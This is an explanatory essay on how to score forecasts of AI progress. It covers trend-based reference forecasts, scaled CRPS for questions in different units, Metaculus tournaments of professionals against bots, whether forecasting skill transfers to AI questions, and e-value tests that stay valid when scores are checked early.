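Trend extrapolation is a harder reference to beat on a benchmark that is moving quickly. To turn a trend into a distribution, the scorer needs to know how far off similar extrapolations have been. If a hypothetical benchmark's record rose from 20% to 40% in a year, another year of the same progress in log-odds would bring it to 64%, which would be the reference's median. If the errors of past one-year extrapolations had a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, the reference's 90% quantile would be 83%. About 11% of the distribution would lie below the current record. A record can't fall, so the scorer moves that probability to exactly 40%, which represents no change.

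Milestone dates can also have a rough climatology. Of the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI, 10 arrived within five and a half years, which corresponds to a constant chance of 6.6% a year for each milestone. At that rate, each milestone on a new list would have a 49% chance of arriving within ten years. The rate may be too high if the new list is harder, so the scorer has to set it before any of the new outcomes are known.

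Publishing skill against both "no change" and the trend is worthwhile because individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament beat neither. But MacKay warns against comparing skill across different sets of questions. Always forecasting the average frequency gives a Brier score of 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score in both towns, but it lowers skill by 4 percentage points in the wet town and by 11 in the dry one.

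### Questions measured in different units

Averaging the CRPS over questions with different units can let a single question decide the result. Suppose G's CRPS is 2.4 percentage points on each of nine benchmarks and H's is 3.0. On a tenth question, about revenue, G's CRPS is $39 billion and H's is $30 billion. If the scorer ignores the units and averages the numbers, H wins with the lower average, 5.70 to G's 6.06, despite doing worse on nine of the ten questions.

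Using the same unit throughout doesn't solve this. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, consider two quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. An error of the same size relative to the uncertainty adds ten times as much CRPS for the second quantity, so a model that predicts the second well will probably score better overall even if it is much worse on the first. Distant, uncertain AI milestones would dominate the overall score in the same way.

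The simplest remedy is to divide each CRPS by the width of the question's range, as Metaculus did in its 2023 review. This keeps the score proper, but it gives the question writer a lot of influence over the result. If each benchmark's range is 100 points wide, G wins when the revenue range is $500 billion wide, but H wins when it is $100 billion wide.

Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that takes its scale from the forecast. Written so that lower is better, it is

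E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, as before. The first term measures the miss relative to the forecast's own spread. The second term penalises spread, which stops forecasters from winning by being vague. The result is a proper score under which a small error, measured relative to the true uncertainty, costs the same on every question. Changing years to months adds the same constant to everyone's score.

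The scaled score also reverses the CRPS result in the running example. For the arrival in October 2026, A scores 2.50 and B scores 1.93, so B wins, as it does under the log score. A missed by less time, but the miss was much larger relative to the uncertainty A had stated. The scaled score breaks down for a forecast with no spread, so it can't score a "no change" forecast unless the scorer adds some spread.

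A scorer may want large quantities to count for more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases by county, where equal weighting would give people in small counties more influence than people in large ones. Someone forecasting revenue at several AI companies might care most about the largest, and in that case the ordinary CRPS in dollars is appropriate.

The remaining remedy, dividing by the reference's score on each question, can be improper. Suppose the reference gives an event 20%. Its Brier score will be 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes a forecaster's errors count 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the chance is 50% would get the best expected score by reporting 6%. Averaging over many independent questions before taking the ratio would help, but a set of AI questions may carry only as much information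 as three independent ones. Subtracting the reference's score always keeps the scoring proper, because the forecaster can't influence the reference's score.

### Professionals against bots in 2026

In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. That is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 50.13% instead of 50%. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart more than nine times in ten.

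The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a 95% interval for the professionals' true lead runs from roughly −6 to +6.5 points. The result is compatible with a modest advantage for either side. The earlier spring tournament gives a rough idea of how many questions it would take to show which side is better. The professionals led by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 4.9, so the difference on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, detecting a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 independent questions, and detecting a lead of 0.26 points would take about 38,000, or more than 350 tournaments of the same size.

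Large gaps are much easier to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the professionals ahead of the bots by 20 points on only 93 questions, with an interval from 11.4 to 28.6 and a p-value of 0.00001. The drop from 20 points to 1.25 in the spring is about four times its standard error, so the bots have almost certainly closed much of the gap. The further drop to 0.26 in the summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784).

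Counting leaderboard places adds little evidence of skill. Professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in the spring and six in the summer, but Metaculus cautions that the more individuals it compares, the more likely it is that at least one is misranked by chance.

### Does general forecasting skill carry over to AI?

Most questions in these tournaments have nothing to do with AI milestones. One, for example, asked for the average price of petrol in the United States. On general questions like this, AI systems now appear to be about as good as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026 for the institute's own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that "parity" here means the two are statistically indistinguishable, so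 there could still be a real difference too small to detect.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it did. That miss alone is weak evidence of poor skill, since about one in twenty of a calibrated forecaster's 5% forecasts should come true. The repeated misses are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because they share the same trend in AI progress. Alexander also notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

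Forecasters with excellent general records disagree about AI. Sempere points out that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, was relatively bullish about AI's effects, while the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its persuasion tournament were more bearish. If they disagree this much, a general record can't be a reliable guide to AI's long-run effects. Sempere also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of slow technological change, when predicting the status quo was usually right.

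Skill may not carry over in the other direction either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions were mostly right, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly weren't. This is only one forecaster's record, but it fits the persuasion tournament, where the experts' advantage on AI benchmarks didn't extend to climate technology. A good record on elections is some evidence of careful reasoning and calibration. It is much weaker evidence of having the right view of how fast AI is improving, which mostly determines a forecaster's score on AI benchmark questions.

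### Checking the scores as questions resolve

AI questions resolve over many years, and readers will look at the scores before the last one resolves. If a scorer runs an ordinary test at the 5% level at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, two equally good forecasters will appear different about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, stress that the classical tests are valid only when the scorer fixes the evaluation period in advance.

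Their alternative uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It works like the money a gambler holds after betting one unit against the hypothesis at fair odds. The scorer can keep multiplying e-values as results arrive, and if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the scorer checks. In simulations, these tests detected miscalibration about as well as tests that don't allow early looks.

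B's density at the actual arrival date was about 5 times A's. This ratio is an e-value against the hypothesis that A's distribution was right, and its reciprocal, 0.2, is a conservative p-value. That is much weaker evidence than the 1-in-340 chance that A's distribution gave to so early an arrival. The test loses power because it has to remain valid no matter when we stop.

*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) applies the idea to the difference between two forecasters' scores. In a simple version, suppose the first forecaster gives an event 20% and the second gives it 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.48 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't. The scorer starts with 1 and multiplies by 1.48 after a "yes" and by 0.68 after a "no". If the two forecasts are equally good on average, the true chance is 40% and the average multiplier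 is 1. Eight such questions in a row resolving "yes" would bring the product to 23, which would count as significant.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one still averages at most 1 given everything that has already resolved. Eight benchmark questions that all resolve at the end of 2027 fail this condition, because the same trend drives them all. But the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other. The scorer can therefore take the forecasts that stood at the start of each year, average the e-values within that year, and multiply the yearly averages. If the second forecaster won every question by the same margin, the product would reach 7.1 after five years and pass 20 after eight.
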